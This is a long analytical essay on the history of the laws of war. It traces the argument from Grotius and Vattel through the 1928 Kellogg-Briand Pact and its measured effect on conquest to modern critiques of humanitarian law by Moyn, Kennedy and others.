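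Chapter 12 concerns relations between nations that have no judge. Each state has a right to decide for itself what justice requires, and others who judge its conduct invade its liberty. If only the just side had the rights of war, both sides would claim to be just. Each would treat the other's soldiers as robbers and call on every other state to punish them, so the war would become bloodier and harder to end, and neutrals would be drawn in. No one could be sure of owning anything taken in war (§188).

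Vattel therefore leaves strict justice to the sovereign's conscience and gives nations a second set of rules for dealing with one another, which he calls the voluntary law of nations. Under it, a war that meets the formal requirements is regular, whatever its cause, and counts as just on both sides "as to its effects" (§190). Anything the law allows one side to do, it also allows the other (§191). Vattel insists that this gives the unjust side no true right, only impunity and the outward effects of law (§192). He compares the unjust sovereign to a debtor who refuses to pay because the time limit for suing him has passed, and who does wrong even though the court will not make him pay.

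Much of this is already in Grotius, though Vattel is kinder to people caught in a war. Grotius had found that even the killing of infants was exempt from punishment. Vattel lets each side do only what would be lawful in a just war, so when soldiers massacre the people of a captured town, he blames barbarous custom and says the law does not authorise it.

Vattel also gave the rules a new foundation that is worse for abolitionists. Grotius had based the law of nations on consent, but Vattel objected that such consent is hard to prove and would bind only the nations that had given it. He argued that natural law requires nations to accept the voluntary law, and that it supplies their consent if they refuse (§192). Nations can abandon a custom they have made, but on Vattel's account a nation that rejected these rules would violate the rights of others. But his argument depends on nations having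 no common judge, so it would no longer hold if they set up a court with authority over them.

### Impunity without a right

Vattel distinguishes impunity from a right, but it is unclear what difference this would make to a king who seizes a harbour without a just claim. He should recognise in conscience that he is a robber. But Vattel says that everything acquired in a regular war is validly acquired whatever the cause, and that no one may judge whether a nation's claims were reasonable (§195). Foreign governments must therefore treat the harbour as the king's. According to Vattel, nations have seldom disputed a conqueror's title unless his war lacked even a plausible pretext, and a king with legal advisers can usually find such a pretext.

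The comparison with the debtor makes this look fairer than it is. A creditor loses his claim because he had years to sue and waited too long, whereas the owner of the harbour never had a court to go to.

Selective quotation can also easily hide the distinction. Vattel says that an enemy who fights by the rules has "the same pretensions to justice as we ourselves have" (§190). A diplomat could quote this sentence and leave out the previous chapter, where Vattel says the same enemy may be guilty of every death in the war.

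By the early twentieth century, international law had lost the distinction. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, in a 1946 essay that *Glories of the Grotian Tradition* (2013) excerpts at length, says that before the League of Nations, states claimed and had a right to go to war even to destroy other states' legal rights. Vattel would have called such a war a crime. The change counts against his hope that conscience and outward law could work side by side, since the outward law survived without the duty in conscience. But it does not show that his book caused the change. States also had their own reasons to prefer a law that did not require them to justify going to war.

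### Grotius's defenders

Writing just after the First World War, the Dutch jurist Cornelis van Vollenhoven blamed Vattel, not Grotius, for this outcome. In *The Third Law of Nations*, a chapter of his history of international law, van Vollenhoven (1919) argued that Vattel had let Europe keep Grotius's impressive system of duties while ensuring that it did not hinder rulers. He admired Grotius with little reserve. The Dutch magazine *De Gids* recalled in 1944 that he had called Grotius's 1625 book creative and prophetic.

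Van Vollenhoven was too generous to Grotius, who had already given both sides impunity and secure title and left the rest to conscience. But Grotius differed from Vattel in one large way that counts in his favour. Lauterpacht points out that Grotius told subjects to refuse to serve in an unjust war, and even in one whose justice was doubtful. Vattel told them to give their sovereign the benefit of the doubt. A king who ignored his conscience would still need an army, so Grotius's moral rules had a possible means of enforcement that Vattel took away, though this leaves open how many soldiers ever refused on these grounds.

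Lauterpacht's defence is more persuasive because he concedes so much. He complains that readers often cannot tell what Grotius thought the law was, since Grotius sets out natural law, the law of nations, the Gospel, honour and charity without ranking them. He thinks Grotius went far towards turning barbarous practices into law. He notes that Gustavus Adolphus carried Grotius's book while his armies burned the countryside to starve the enemy. War became less savage in the following century, but Lauterpacht is not sure Grotius had anything to do with it. The American jurist Henry Wheaton, writing about a century before Lauterpacht, had thought Grotius's influence wholly good.

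Lauterpacht values Grotius for denying that states have an absolute right to make war. Many writers on statecraft held that a ruler may do whatever his state's interests require, a doctrine known as reason of state. Grotius rejected it and held rulers to the same moral law as private people. For centuries states acted on the opposite view, but Lauterpacht argues that it never fully displaced the distinction between just and unjust wars. On this reading, Grotius's book was useful mainly to later reformers, who did not have to invent the idea that a war could be illegal. Lauterpacht admits that estimating how far Grotius restrained anyone in the meantime would be speculation. Scholars have also long disputed how much of this "Grotian tradition" comes from Grotius and how much from Lauterpacht.

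The political scientist Paul Carrese defends the permissions themselves. In Liberty Matters' *The Moderation of Grotius*, part of a 2014 online debate, he reads Grotius as a jurist who cared more about making wars fewer and milder than about a tidy theory. Grotius sought a position between Christian pacifism and the view that anything is lawful in war. Permissions that "cut off" endless disputes kept third countries out of a conflict, and he could then ask rulers to behave better than the law required. Carrese thinks Grotius had prepared for this from the start by appealing to a "law of charity" stricter than natural law.

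As evidence of success, Carrese notes that Grotius influenced Montesquieu, who influenced the American founders, and that George Washington owned a copy of the book. This shows that cautious statesmen took Grotius seriously, but so did Gustavus Adolphus, and their admiration doesn't show whether they fought fewer wars because of Grotius.

The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón, whose essay *Hugo Grotius on War and the State* (2014) began the debate, is harder on Grotius. He says the permissions are so many and so inhumane that they almost overrule the moral principles. Grotius held that the law of nations may permit what natural law forbids. Tesón thinks Grotius could hold this only because natural law also tells us to keep agreements, and nations had agreed to the permissions. But rulers made these agreements, and the civilians who lost protection under them had not given up their right to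 live. Tesón sees Grotius's later appeals to conscience as exhortation.

Eric Mack, another philosopher in the exchange, suggests, in what he calls a "wild hypothesis", that Grotius listed the horrors of the law of nations so that readers would stop treating it as a guide to conduct. This would explain why Grotius gives so many repellent examples and then retracts nearly everything. It fits less well with Grotius's practical argument about neutrals, and Mack doesn't claim much confidence in it.

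### A conscience that permits war

Most of this dispute is about whether Grotius's moral rules were strong enough to restrain conduct that the law permitted. Tuck, a historian of political thought, argues instead that the moral rules themselves allowed a great deal of war. He calls Grotius "much more of an apologist for aggression and violence" than many of his more peaceful contemporaries.

Tuck points first to private war, which Grotius had already defended for the Dutch East India Company. Grotius held that individuals had the right to punish wrongdoers before any state existed, and that states got this right from them. According to Tuck, Grotius was still advising the company when he wrote *The Law of War and Peace*.

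The right to punish also covered wrongs done to other people. Grotius thought a ruler could justly attack pirates, cannibals and people who mistreated their parents, even if they had never harmed him (II.20.40). He knew that this contradicted Francisco de Vitoria, the leading Spanish theorist of the conquest of Mexico and Peru, who had required that the attacker be injured or have some authority over the people attacked. Tuck adds that Grotius's theory of property allowed farmers to settle on land that hunters were not cultivating, and to punish the hunters if they resisted. Grotius did not, however, allow wars to impose Christianity.

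A short essay from the Hoover Institution also says that Grotius weakened the just war tradition more than he codified it. But Tesón finds Grotius's list of just causes strict and ahead of its time, since it rules out wars for territory or glory. The text supports both readings. The list is strict about the usual quarrels of European princes, but it also allows war as punishment, a ground so broad that a company with warships in Asia could use it to justify many of its attacks.

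If Tuck is right, a ruler who took Grotius's moral teaching seriously might have fought more wars than a cynical one, because he would have felt entitled to punish strangers. Kant rejected this justification for war, arguing that one state cannot punish another because neither has authority over the other. Tuck's evidence, like Kant's, is about what the doctrine allowed, and he doesn't identify a war that would not have happened without it.

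In *The Laws of War in International Thought* (2020), the political theorist Pablo Kalmanovitz distinguishes the just war tradition, which focused on just causes, from a tradition of "regular war", in which jurists asked what makes a war a public contest between sovereigns and what both sides may then do. On his reading, equal treatment of the two sides is central to the theory of Grotius and Vattel, not just a result of their giving up on justice. This better explains their argument about neutral judges. It also makes it more important to ask who was excluded, such as pirates and rebels.

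### The alternative to writing rules

Neither Rousseau nor Kant thought that jurists should stop writing rules for war. Rousseau wrote that a just prince may seize public property in enemy territory but respects the lives and goods of individuals, and that soldiers may kill the enemy's defenders only while they are armed. Bachofen, a scholar of Rousseau's political thought, notes that Rousseau considered international law a fantasy but still thought seriously about how law could govern war. Kant wanted to ban the use of assassins and poisoners and the breaking of surrender agreements, because he thought that enemies who can't trust each other at all will never make peace, and their war will become one of extermination.

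Kant also considered how a law could permit something only temporarily. In a footnote to the essay, which Jonathan Bennett's version, *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), partly paraphrases, he discusses permissions built into a prohibition, where the law forbids a thing but allows some delay in ending it. His article on standing armies works this way. States must abolish them in time, but may delay as long as they don't lose sight of the goal. Such a rule avoids suggesting that standing armies are acceptable, but Kant set no date, and a government can postpone abolition for a very long time while sincerely intending it.

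Wars would probably have been crueller if jurists had written nothing about how to fight them. If the law protects only the just side, each army has a reason to hang its prisoners as murderers, and the other will retaliate. Vattel predicted this, and Kant similarly feared extermination. The jurists' silence would have reduced the number of wars only if rulers had depended on their approval, and Kant's remark that no state ever listened to them makes that hard to believe.

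But a lawmaker can separate the two things Grotius and Vattel offered rulers together, impunity for soldiers and secure title to conquered land. Impunity protects prisoners on both sides and gives a king little, while secure title mainly helps the conqueror. Vattel defended secure title for the certainty it gave, but uncertainty might have deterred some conquerors. Other states could have refused to recognise a conquest and still treated the soldiers who carried it out as prisoners of war. States began to separate the two this way after they renounced war in 1928, a change that Hathaway and Shapiro consider decisive.

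## The outlawing of war in 1928

On 27 August 1928 fifteen governments, including those of the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) in Paris. It has two articles of substance. In the first, the parties condemn the use of war to settle disputes between countries and promise to give it up as a tool of policy. In the second, they agree to settle all their disputes by peaceful means. The treaty is usually called the Kellogg-Briand Pact, after the American secretary of state Frank Kellogg and the French foreign minister Aristide Briand. Within two years sixty-three countries, nearly every state at the time, had joined.

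The Pact created no court, army or penalty, and one American senator called it an "international kiss". Every major belligerent in the Second World War was a party to it, as a review on the legal website Lawfare notes. Historians mostly treated it as a joke until 2017, when the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in *The Internationalists* that it was among the most transformative events in human history. If they are right, states can weaken a dangerous practice by withdrawing permission for it, even when they cannot enforce the ban.

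### Laws of war and laws against war

Salmon Levinson, a corporate lawyer in Chicago, started the American campaign to outlaw war. *When the World Outlawed War* (Swanson, 2011) quotes a passage from August 1917 in which Levinson asked for laws against war instead of laws of war. He observed that there are no laws of murdering or poisoning, only laws against them. He published his proposal in *The New Republic* in March 1918. According to Mulder's *The Rise and Fall of Euro-American Inter-State War*, the campaigners thought it foolish to try to make war more humane, because they believed the law should ban war itself.

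Levinson's complaint fitted the law of his day. *The Outlawry of War*, a law journal article from the mid-1920s, explains that going to war was then "neither legal nor illegal". The law didn't regulate how a war began but had many rules for what followed. So a state had only a weak permission to start a war, while the people who fought had the strong permissions that Grotius described.

Other reformers wanted to make states wait before fighting. Konishi's Japanese article on Levinson describes the plan of the League to Enforce Peace, an American group. Members would have had to take their disputes to a court or council first, and the others would have used economic and then military pressure against any member that attacked before doing so. But the plan did not provide for enforcing the court's judgment. Similarly, under the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), a state that disliked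 the outcome of the League's procedure could lawfully go to war after three months.

Levinson also opposed banning only aggressive war. *Chicago’s unknown hero of peace*, from the campaign group World BEYOND War, quotes him comparing such a ban to outlawing only "aggressive duelling" and leaving "defensive duelling" intact. Any duellist could presumably have claimed to be defending his honour.

James Shotwell, a Columbia University historian who also promoted the Pact, hoped it would lead the United States into a system of sanctions backed by arms. Levinson thought such a system would let powerful states rule the world, and he relied instead on law to change people's habits. Both men could support the Pact because it did not mention enforcement. It did not mention self-defence either, but governments claimed that right anyway, and Kellogg exempted anything the United States did under the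 Monroe Doctrine, its claim to police the Americas.

### Four rules that needed war to be legal

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that before 1928 war was a legal procedure, which states used to enforce their claims because no court could. As late as the 1840s, President James Polk justified the American conquest of Mexican territory partly as a way of collecting unpaid debts. Four other rules depended on war being a lawful way to settle claims. The winner could keep the land it took, and nobody could prosecute those who had killed to take it. A state could also force another to sign a treaty by threatening war, since it was only threatening to do something lawful. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not cut off trade with only the aggressor.

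| Subject | Rule before 1928 | Rule that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The conqueror gains title | Other states refuse to recognise it |
| Killing in war | No court may punish it | Courts may try leaders for waging aggressive war |
| Forced treaties | They bind the weaker state | They have no legal force |
| Neutrality | Neutrals must be impartial | Neutrals may punish the aggressor and help the victim |

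The Pact mentions none of these subjects. Lawyers and officials spent about twenty years working out its implications. In an interview reprinted as *what's the difference?* (2022), Shapiro summarises the result: states had prohibited force and also removed "the legal consequences or benefits of going to war".

The Japanese army invaded Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China, in September 1931. Under the old rules Japan could have gained the territory by conquering it or by forcing China to sign it away, and the United States would have had to accept either. But Japan had ratified the Pact, on 24 July 1929 according to *Kellogg-Briand Pact 1928* (1928). On 7 January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, sent identical notes to Japan and China. According to the U.S. State Department record, he wrote that the American government did not intend to recognise "any situation,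 treaty or agreement" brought about by means that violated the Pact. The words "situation" and "treaty" covered both conquest and forced cession.

The League of Nations adopted the same policy that year. Hathaway and Shapiro say that non-recognition made conquered land less valuable, because the conqueror could not easily sell its resources or even get mail delivered there. But Japan kept expanding, as EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine* notes, and held Manchuria until it lost the Second World War.

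Abbott Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, thought Stimson's policy was dangerous. The Harvard Crimson's *Lowell Warns of Danger if Policy* reports his argument that the policy might make relations between states more uncertain than if nobody had signed the Pact. If China and Japan ended their conflict by an agreement, other countries might disregard it. Vattel had defended secure title for much the same reason. Lowell was right that the policy made titles less certain, but that uncertainty was also meant to discourage conquest.

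Neutrality changed next, as the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht argued in a memorandum for the American attorney general, Robert Jackson, that the Pact had destroyed the legal basis for strict impartiality. Jackson used the argument in a 1941 speech to defend sending military aid to Britain while the United States was still officially at peace. After the war, the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg for waging aggressive war. States had thus ended the conqueror's reward without ending ordinary soldiers' immunity for lawful killing.

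### Counting conquests

Hathaway and Shapiro tested their theory with data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and territorial changes. They and eighteen law students examined more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014 and identified 254 that involved military conflict. They compared the period before the Pact, the twenty years after it, and the period since. They ended the middle period in 1948 because post-war treaties allowed some transfers of territory until then.

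| Period | Conquests per year | Land taken per year | Average state's risk of conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 sq km | 1.33% a year |
| 1929–1948 | Slightly fewer | Slightly less | 1.8% a year |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 sq km | Once or twice in a thousand years |

*Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a Gulf News reprint of an article by the two professors, expresses the risk in the first row as roughly one conquest in a human lifetime. After 1948, conquests per year were 79 per cent lower than before the Pact, and the area taken was 95 per cent lower.

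The middle row shows that conquest was about as common in the two decades after the Pact as before it, which is awkward for their theory. They reply that conquerors no longer kept what they took. Other states refused to recognise most of the seizures made between 1928 and 1949, and all of the unrecognised ones except Taiwan were later reversed. On this account, the ban first made conquest less secure and later made it rarer.

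Treating 1816–1928 as one period also hides an earlier decline. Spain Bradley's review, *The Internationalists* (2018), quotes the book's figures for the late nineteenth century, when states took between 5.9 and 8.8 million square kilometres a decade, much of it in Africa. That is two to three times the average for 1816–1928. Mulder's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* points out that the area taken per decade was already falling after the 1890s, partly because empires were running out of land to seize. Comparing everything before 1928 with everything after 1948 therefore makes the break look sharper than it was.

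In a blog post about the article, Pezeshk reports that one researcher suggested problems with the Correlates of War records cast doubt on the whole decline. Gary Goertz, Paul Diehl and Alexandru Balas also found, in a separate book, that conquest became extremely rare after the Second World War. But Goertz and Diehl had helped write the paper describing the territorial data that Hathaway and Shapiro cite, so their finding is not fully independent confirmation.

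### Causes other than the Pact

In *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* (2019), the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal argues that states had begun to turn against war well before 1928. His best example is war to collect debts, the kind Polk claimed to be fighting. In the second Hague Convention of 1907, states agreed not to use force to collect contract debts owed to their citizens unless the debtor refused arbitration, obstructed it or ignored the award. Brazeal cites the political scientist Martha Finnemore, who found that European states stopped intervening to collect such debts after 1907. *The Internationalists* mentions the convention in a single footnote.

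The convention is also evidence against Levinson's view. It allowed some debt-collection wars on stated conditions, the sort of half-measure he thought would preserve war, yet the practice ended. This is only one case, and creditors may have had other reasons to stop, because the United States had opposed such wars since at least 1885.

Brazeal then offers a simpler explanation of why conquests did not last. Nearly all the conquerors between 1928 and 1945 were Axis powers, and they lost the war. The winners kept land they took after 1928 and the losers gave up land they took before it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the Pact had determined which conquests were undone. The Soviet Union held Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which it took in 1940, until 1991, and it gained more land from several countries when the war ended. France took a small piece of Italy. Japan lost Korea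 and Italy lost Libya, both of which they had conquered before 1928.

Hathaway and Shapiro treat these cases as exceptions, and note that the victors took much less land than victors had in earlier wars. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Britain and the United States had declared that they sought no new territory. But the Charter does not mention the Pact, and Brazeal finds no evidence in the book that the officials who drew the post-war borders worried about what the Pact allowed. Brazeal's argument is stronger, because if the Pact had guided the settlement, somebody at the negotiations should have cited it, as Stimson did in 1932.

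The large fall in conquest came after 1945, when many other things had changed as well. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. Democracy and trade spread, the United States protected many countries, and the United Nations Charter prohibited force again, this time with a Security Council that could authorise action against an aggressor. In a debate about the book in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist John Mueller argues that the First World War had already turned people against war, and he thinks the world would have turned out much the same without the Pact. The historian Daniel Gorman adds that states became better at governing their own territory and so had less reason to take anyone else's.

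Hathaway and Shapiro answer that better government might explain why conquest stopped being worthwhile, but not why people now regard it as a crime. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, other governments were outraged, not merely puzzled. This is a good reply about attitudes, but it doesn't explain why conquests became rarer, which was Gorman's subject. Their reply to Mueller is stronger. Stimson said in his note that he was acting on the Pact, and they doubt that without it the United States would have refused to recognise a conquest in 1932. They accept that some other legal ban would probably have come later, and that the Pact needed a world war and the United Nations to take effect.

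### War under other names

A ban may also lead people to continue the practice under another name. Stephen Wertheim, a historian in the same debate, argues that this happened to war. Before 1928, a state that declared war gained legal protection. Afterwards, a declaration mostly invited criticism, so governments said they were defending themselves, enforcing the law or taking measures short of war. The United States Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, though presidents have sent troops into many battles.

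Declarations of war had been useful to others besides the attackers, because a formal state of war brought rules that a weaker side could invoke. It was unclear whether those rules applied to undeclared wars until the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which cover armed conflicts between states whether or not anyone has declared war. Lawmakers can therefore keep a forbidden practice subject to law, but they have to write rules for how people carry it out, which Levinson had hoped to avoid.

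His fear about defensive duelling also proved justified. The day before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, SS men in Polish uniforms staged an attack on a German radio station so that Hitler could claim self-defence. The Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt had argued earlier that the Pact did not really outlaw war. He said powerful states would use its exceptions to fight when they liked and would condemn their enemies for breaking it. Neither Schmitt nor Wertheim shows that the ban led to more wars, but it clearly changed the reasons governments gave for going to war.

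Wertheim also makes the charge, harder to dismiss, that the Pact protected the gains of Britain, France and the United States after they had already taken most of what they wanted. Germany, Italy and Japan feared that they would remain second-rate powers forever unless they seized land quickly. A ban that lets existing holders keep what they have can start a rush among those who have less. But the Axis governments had many other motives, and conquest did not become much more frequent after 1928.

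Conquest is also only one kind of war. Wertheim complains that Levinson's movement wanted to end all wars, but that Hathaway and Shapiro claim success by counting only those that took land. They exclude the 1953 coup in Iran, which the CIA helped to organise, and the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956, because neither power annexed the country. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that territory used to be one of the main reasons for war, but they concede that civil wars have become more common, partly because weak states that a neighbour would once have conquered now survive.

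### Crimea and after

In 2019 Gorman still thought that Crimea confirmed the rule, since sanctions would show other governments that conquest was not worth it. Mueller called the seizure an opportunistic one-off. Later events have undermined both judgements. Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, calling the war a "special military operation" and claiming self-defence. That September it announced that it was annexing four more Ukrainian regions.

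Other states mostly responded as the post-1928 rules would suggest. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5, compared with the 100 to 11 vote in 2014 against recognising the change in Crimea's status. Western countries imposed sanctions and armed Ukraine without joining the war, which the old law of neutrality would have forbidden. These measures made the war more expensive for Russia but did not prevent it or make Russia withdraw.

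The United States has been less consistent about recognition than it was in Stimson's day. In 2019 it recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. In November 2025 a draft American peace plan for Ukraine proposed recognising Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian, which would mean accepting Russia's possession without quite granting legal title.

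## Humanitarian law and the charge that it sustains war

Governments kept writing rules for how to fight, though the Americans who campaigned to outlaw war thought it foolish to make war more humane. In 1864, twelve European states agreed in the first Geneva Convention to protect wounded soldiers and the people who treated them. Delegates at The Hague drew up codes on weapons, prisoners and occupied territory in 1899 and 1907, borrowing from an order that Abraham Lincoln had issued to the Union army in 1863. Four new Geneva Conventions in 1949 covered the wounded on land, the wounded at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. These treaties contained few rules on bombing. In 1977 the First Additional Protocol prohibited attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. The United States signed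 but never ratified it.

### Gentler wars and longer wars

In Leo Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, Prince Andrei says on the eve of the battle of Borodino that he would take no prisoners. He thinks chivalry lets people play at war, and without it they would fight only for something worth certain death. Tolstoy later became a pacifist and opposed killing prisoners, but he remained suspicious of rules that restrain war. In *Humane* (Klemperer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of a book by the historian Samuel Moyn, Michael Brenes describes Tolstoy's view that rules of war made war legitimate and even encouraged it.

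Many soldiers of the time shared Tolstoy's premise but concluded that brutality was good because it brought a quick peace. Lincoln's order, despite its protections, includes the remark that "sharp wars are brief".

The Austrian novelist Bertha von Suttner took up Tolstoy's cause. According to *Lawless in Gaza* (Moyn, 2026), she attended the 1899 Hague peace conference and was scandalised when it turned into an attempt to make war less brutal. Two years later the first Nobel Peace Prize went jointly to the French pacifist Frédéric Passy and to Henry Dunant, who had helped bring about the 1864 convention. Suttner was furious that Dunant shared the prize, because she thought it was for people who prevented or stopped wars.

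Tolstoy's argument works only if the people who feel the horror of a war can stop it, and often they can't. Moyn calls the Korean War the most brutal of the twentieth century for its intensity and its rate of civilian deaths. It killed four million people in three years, half of them civilians, and little more than a decade later American troops were fighting in Vietnam. The First World War did push governments towards banning war, as Suttner had hoped, but only after four years of slaughter.

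Moyn concedes that Tolstoy and Suttner worried too early, because the rules of their day did little to make war humane. We therefore can't use the nineteenth century to judge whether humane war lasts longer. By the break-even calculation, rules that halve the yearly deaths in a war increase total deaths only if they make it more than twice as long. The American war in Afghanistan lasted almost seven times as long as the Korean War and killed far fewer people. The law was only one of many differences between those wars, but the comparison shows how much longer a gentler war can last and still kill fewer people.

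### Rules that armies could live with

Other critics deny that the rules made war gentler. In *The Legitimation of Violence*, a pair of 1994 law journal articles, Jochnick and Normand argued that governments had deliberately written the laws of war to put military needs first. In their view, the rules forbade little that armies wanted to do and made their conduct look respectable.

Jochnick and Normand's example was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 43 days. Coalition leaders constantly cited international law, both to condemn Iraq and to praise their own restraint, and the war gained a reputation as one of the cleanest in history. Jochnick and Normand replied that most independent studies put civilian deaths above 100,000. Estimates differ enormously, mainly depending on whether they include people who died later from disease and dirty water.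 The coalition had bombed the power stations that ran Iraq's pumps and sewage works, but because these stations also supplied the army, a lawyer could defend each strike as an attack on a military objective.

Jochnick and Normand argued that people who hear that a war was legal tend to think it was just, when it means only that the army followed some technical guidelines. They suggested that this protective image of legality may have increased the destruction in Iraq. To show that it did, they would need some reason to think that the coalition would have bombed less without its lawyers, but commanders who ignore the law do not usually choose fewer targets.

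Kieran Tinkler, a Royal Air Force lawyer, defends the rules in his Lieber Institute article. He points to Article 51(4) of the 1977 protocol, whose detailed ban on indiscriminate attacks went far beyond what armies did at the time. So governments have accepted at least some rules that they did not already follow. Tinkler concedes much of the rest of the criticism, including that states dictated the 1949 conventions from a mixture of self-interest, morality and concern for their legitimacy, and that humanitarian considerations have generally come second to military ones. He thinks this is partly unavoidable, because the best argument for an army to obey the law is that it can do so and still win.

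Jochnick and Normand's charge is also hard to reconcile with Tolstoy's. If the rules never restrained anyone, war stayed as terrible as before, so gentleness can't have prolonged it. Both charges can be true only if the public wrongly believed that war had become gentler.

### A language for armies

In 1914 the Mexican revolutionary Pancho Villa spent hours reading a pamphlet of rules for land warfare that an American general had sent him. Villa found it a funny thing to make laws for war, and remarked that two men fighting in a cantina don't pull out a little book and read the rules (Witt 2011, *The Dismal History of the Laws of War*).

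Modern soldiers do carry the little book, or at least a wallet-sized card. When the Harvard law professor David Kennedy spent some days on an American aircraft carrier in the Persian Gulf, he was struck most by how many regulations governed life on board. In principle, nobody fires a weapon or selects a target without a legal review. In *Modern War and Modern Law*, Kennedy (2007) argues that law has become a language that officers, politicians and humanitarians all use to debate which killings are acceptable. Narrow rules, he says, "permit a great deal—and legitimate what is permitted".

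Kennedy worries most about what humanitarian law does to people's sense of responsibility. A commander whose lawyer agrees that an attack is necessary and proportionate can feel that the law made the decision. Kennedy fears that both sides end up sure of their cause while nobody feels responsible for the dead. The rules can also misdirect outrage. He suggests that the abuse of prisoners was probably not the worst thing that happened in Iraq, although the law of war made it the centre of attention.

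The geographer Craig Jones interviewed more than sixty people for a book on American and Israeli military lawyers, and his findings support Kennedy. According to Maryam Jamshidi's *How Law Can Make War Inhumane and Banal* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), Jones thinks the daily routine of approving targets makes killing unremarkable, and none of the interviews he quotes shows a lawyer with serious moral qualms. Jamshidi points out that he may not have asked about qualms, or that the lawyers may have feared reprisals. Jones also had no comparison group of officers who chose targets without lawyers, and such officers may also have had few qualms.

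Adil Haque, a legal scholar, thinks Kennedy misdescribes the law, because the laws of war limit force but do not authorise it. He argued this on the website Just Security in an exchange with Charles Kels, a US Air Force major, who had described these laws as a self-contained system of "licenses and limitations". Kels asked whether a speed limit of 75 miles an hour in some way permits driving at 70. Haque answered that it doesn't, since a driver doing 70 may still be drunk or unlicensed. Similarly, international law can't both prohibit an invasion and authorise it through its rules on conduct.

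The difficult case for Haque is combatant immunity, a strong permission that prevents an enemy state from trying a soldier for lawful acts of war. Haque replies that this permission is very narrow. It does not bind the soldier's own government or stop an international court from trying a senior commander for the crime of aggression. He adds that the law does not forbid killing a sleeping soldier who would be easy to capture, but that this does not make the killing right.

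Haque is right about the logic. But Kels, an experienced officer writing about the law of his own profession, still took the rules as a licence. If he drew that inference, voters who have never read the Geneva Conventions probably will too.

Tinkler separates these two points by distinguishing normative legitimacy, whether an attack is justified, from empirical legitimacy, whether the public accepts it. To show that a lawful attack can still be wrong, he imagines a commander who bombs a military target mainly in the hope that civilians nearby will die. If the commander has taken all feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive, the attack is lawful, although nearly every theory of just war condemns it. Yet armies rely on the law to make their violence acceptable to the public. During its 1999 Kosovo campaign, NATO stressed that no modern conflict had seen more care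 to comply with the law, and the American military spoke in similar terms about Iraq in 2003. Tinkler also warns that the more humanitarians praise the law as humane, the more it reassures the public about attacks that humanitarians themselves deplore.

### Moyn and the drone campaign

Moyn's *Humane* (2021) makes a different argument from Jochnick and Normand's. He accepts that American wars became less brutal after Vietnam, but objects that Americans came to argue about how their country fought and stopped arguing about whether it should be fighting.

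Moyn compares two scandals. In 1969 Americans saw photographs of the massacre at My Lai, where US soldiers had killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. The photographs strengthened an already large peace movement. When photographs of torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in 2004, no comparable movement existed to use them, and the public debate was about torture and detention. According to Moyn, this let Barack Obama offer a war on terror without torture.

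Drones suited that offer very well, because a drone strike takes no prisoners who could be mistreated. By late 2014 the United States had carried out its five hundredth drone strike in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and the administration's lawyers had supplied a legal framework for the campaign. Moyn cites a *New York Times* account of polls from Obama's presidency, in which large majorities wanted to leave Afghanistan but most people approved of drone strikes, even when a plurality couldn't name the countries the drones were hitting. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 58 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes, although 80 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that they endangered civilians.

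This record fits Moyn's account, but it also fits a simpler one. The drone strikes put no American pilots at risk, were secret, cost far less than an invasion, and had the support of both parties. A government could have kept up such a campaign for years without invoking the Geneva Conventions.

Moyn would need evidence for three more claims to show that humane conduct made the campaign longer. The first is that people accepted the strikes partly because of the rules, and not just because there were no American casualties. The second is that the president would have stopped the strikes without this added support. The third is that stopping them would have meant less war, since he might have sent ground troops or used cruder bombing instead.

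The rules changed during the campaign, which allows a rough test. In 2013 Obama required near certainty that a strike outside active war zones would not harm civilians. Donald Trump loosened this policy in 2017, and strikes in Somalia increased. If the stricter rules had been holding back opposition, it should have grown after Trump loosened them, but no mass movement against the strikes appeared. This is only weak evidence against Moyn's explanation, because few Americans knew about either policy and most were used to drones by then.

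The critics in the forum on his book also raise a problem of timing. Emma Mackinnon recalls that enormous crowds marched against the invasion of Iraq on 15 February 2003. In her view, that movement did oppose the war itself, but lost. In 2007, General David Petraeus persuaded much of the country that American troops had to stay to protect Iraqis, a humanitarian argument for more war that did not depend on rules of conduct. Brenes adds that law often follows an existing consensus, so Americans may have accepted endless war before lawyers set rules for it.

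John Fabian Witt, the Yale historian who retells the Villa story, gives an older example that supports this objection. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson invaded Spanish Florida, and his opponents in Congress asked whether the president had authorised him to go there. By January 1819 a treaty with Spain was about to give Florida to the United States, and criticism of the invasion was unwelcome. Jackson's opponents then spent nearly a month debating whether he had broken the laws of war, quoting Grotius and Vattel, because they had already lost the argument about the invasion. The lawyers who fought over Guantánamo could have turned to the laws of war for the same reason.

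Witt's defence of the laws of war is modest. In a review of *Humane* excerpted on the history site Bunk, he says that law rests on the consent of powerful states, so it was always going to serve their interests to some extent. But until recently those states could legally use appallingly brutal force, and now their lawyers insist on limiting harm to civilians. Containing such power "even at the margins, is no small feat", he writes. Moyn would agree that it is an achievement, but would ask what was sacrificed for it.

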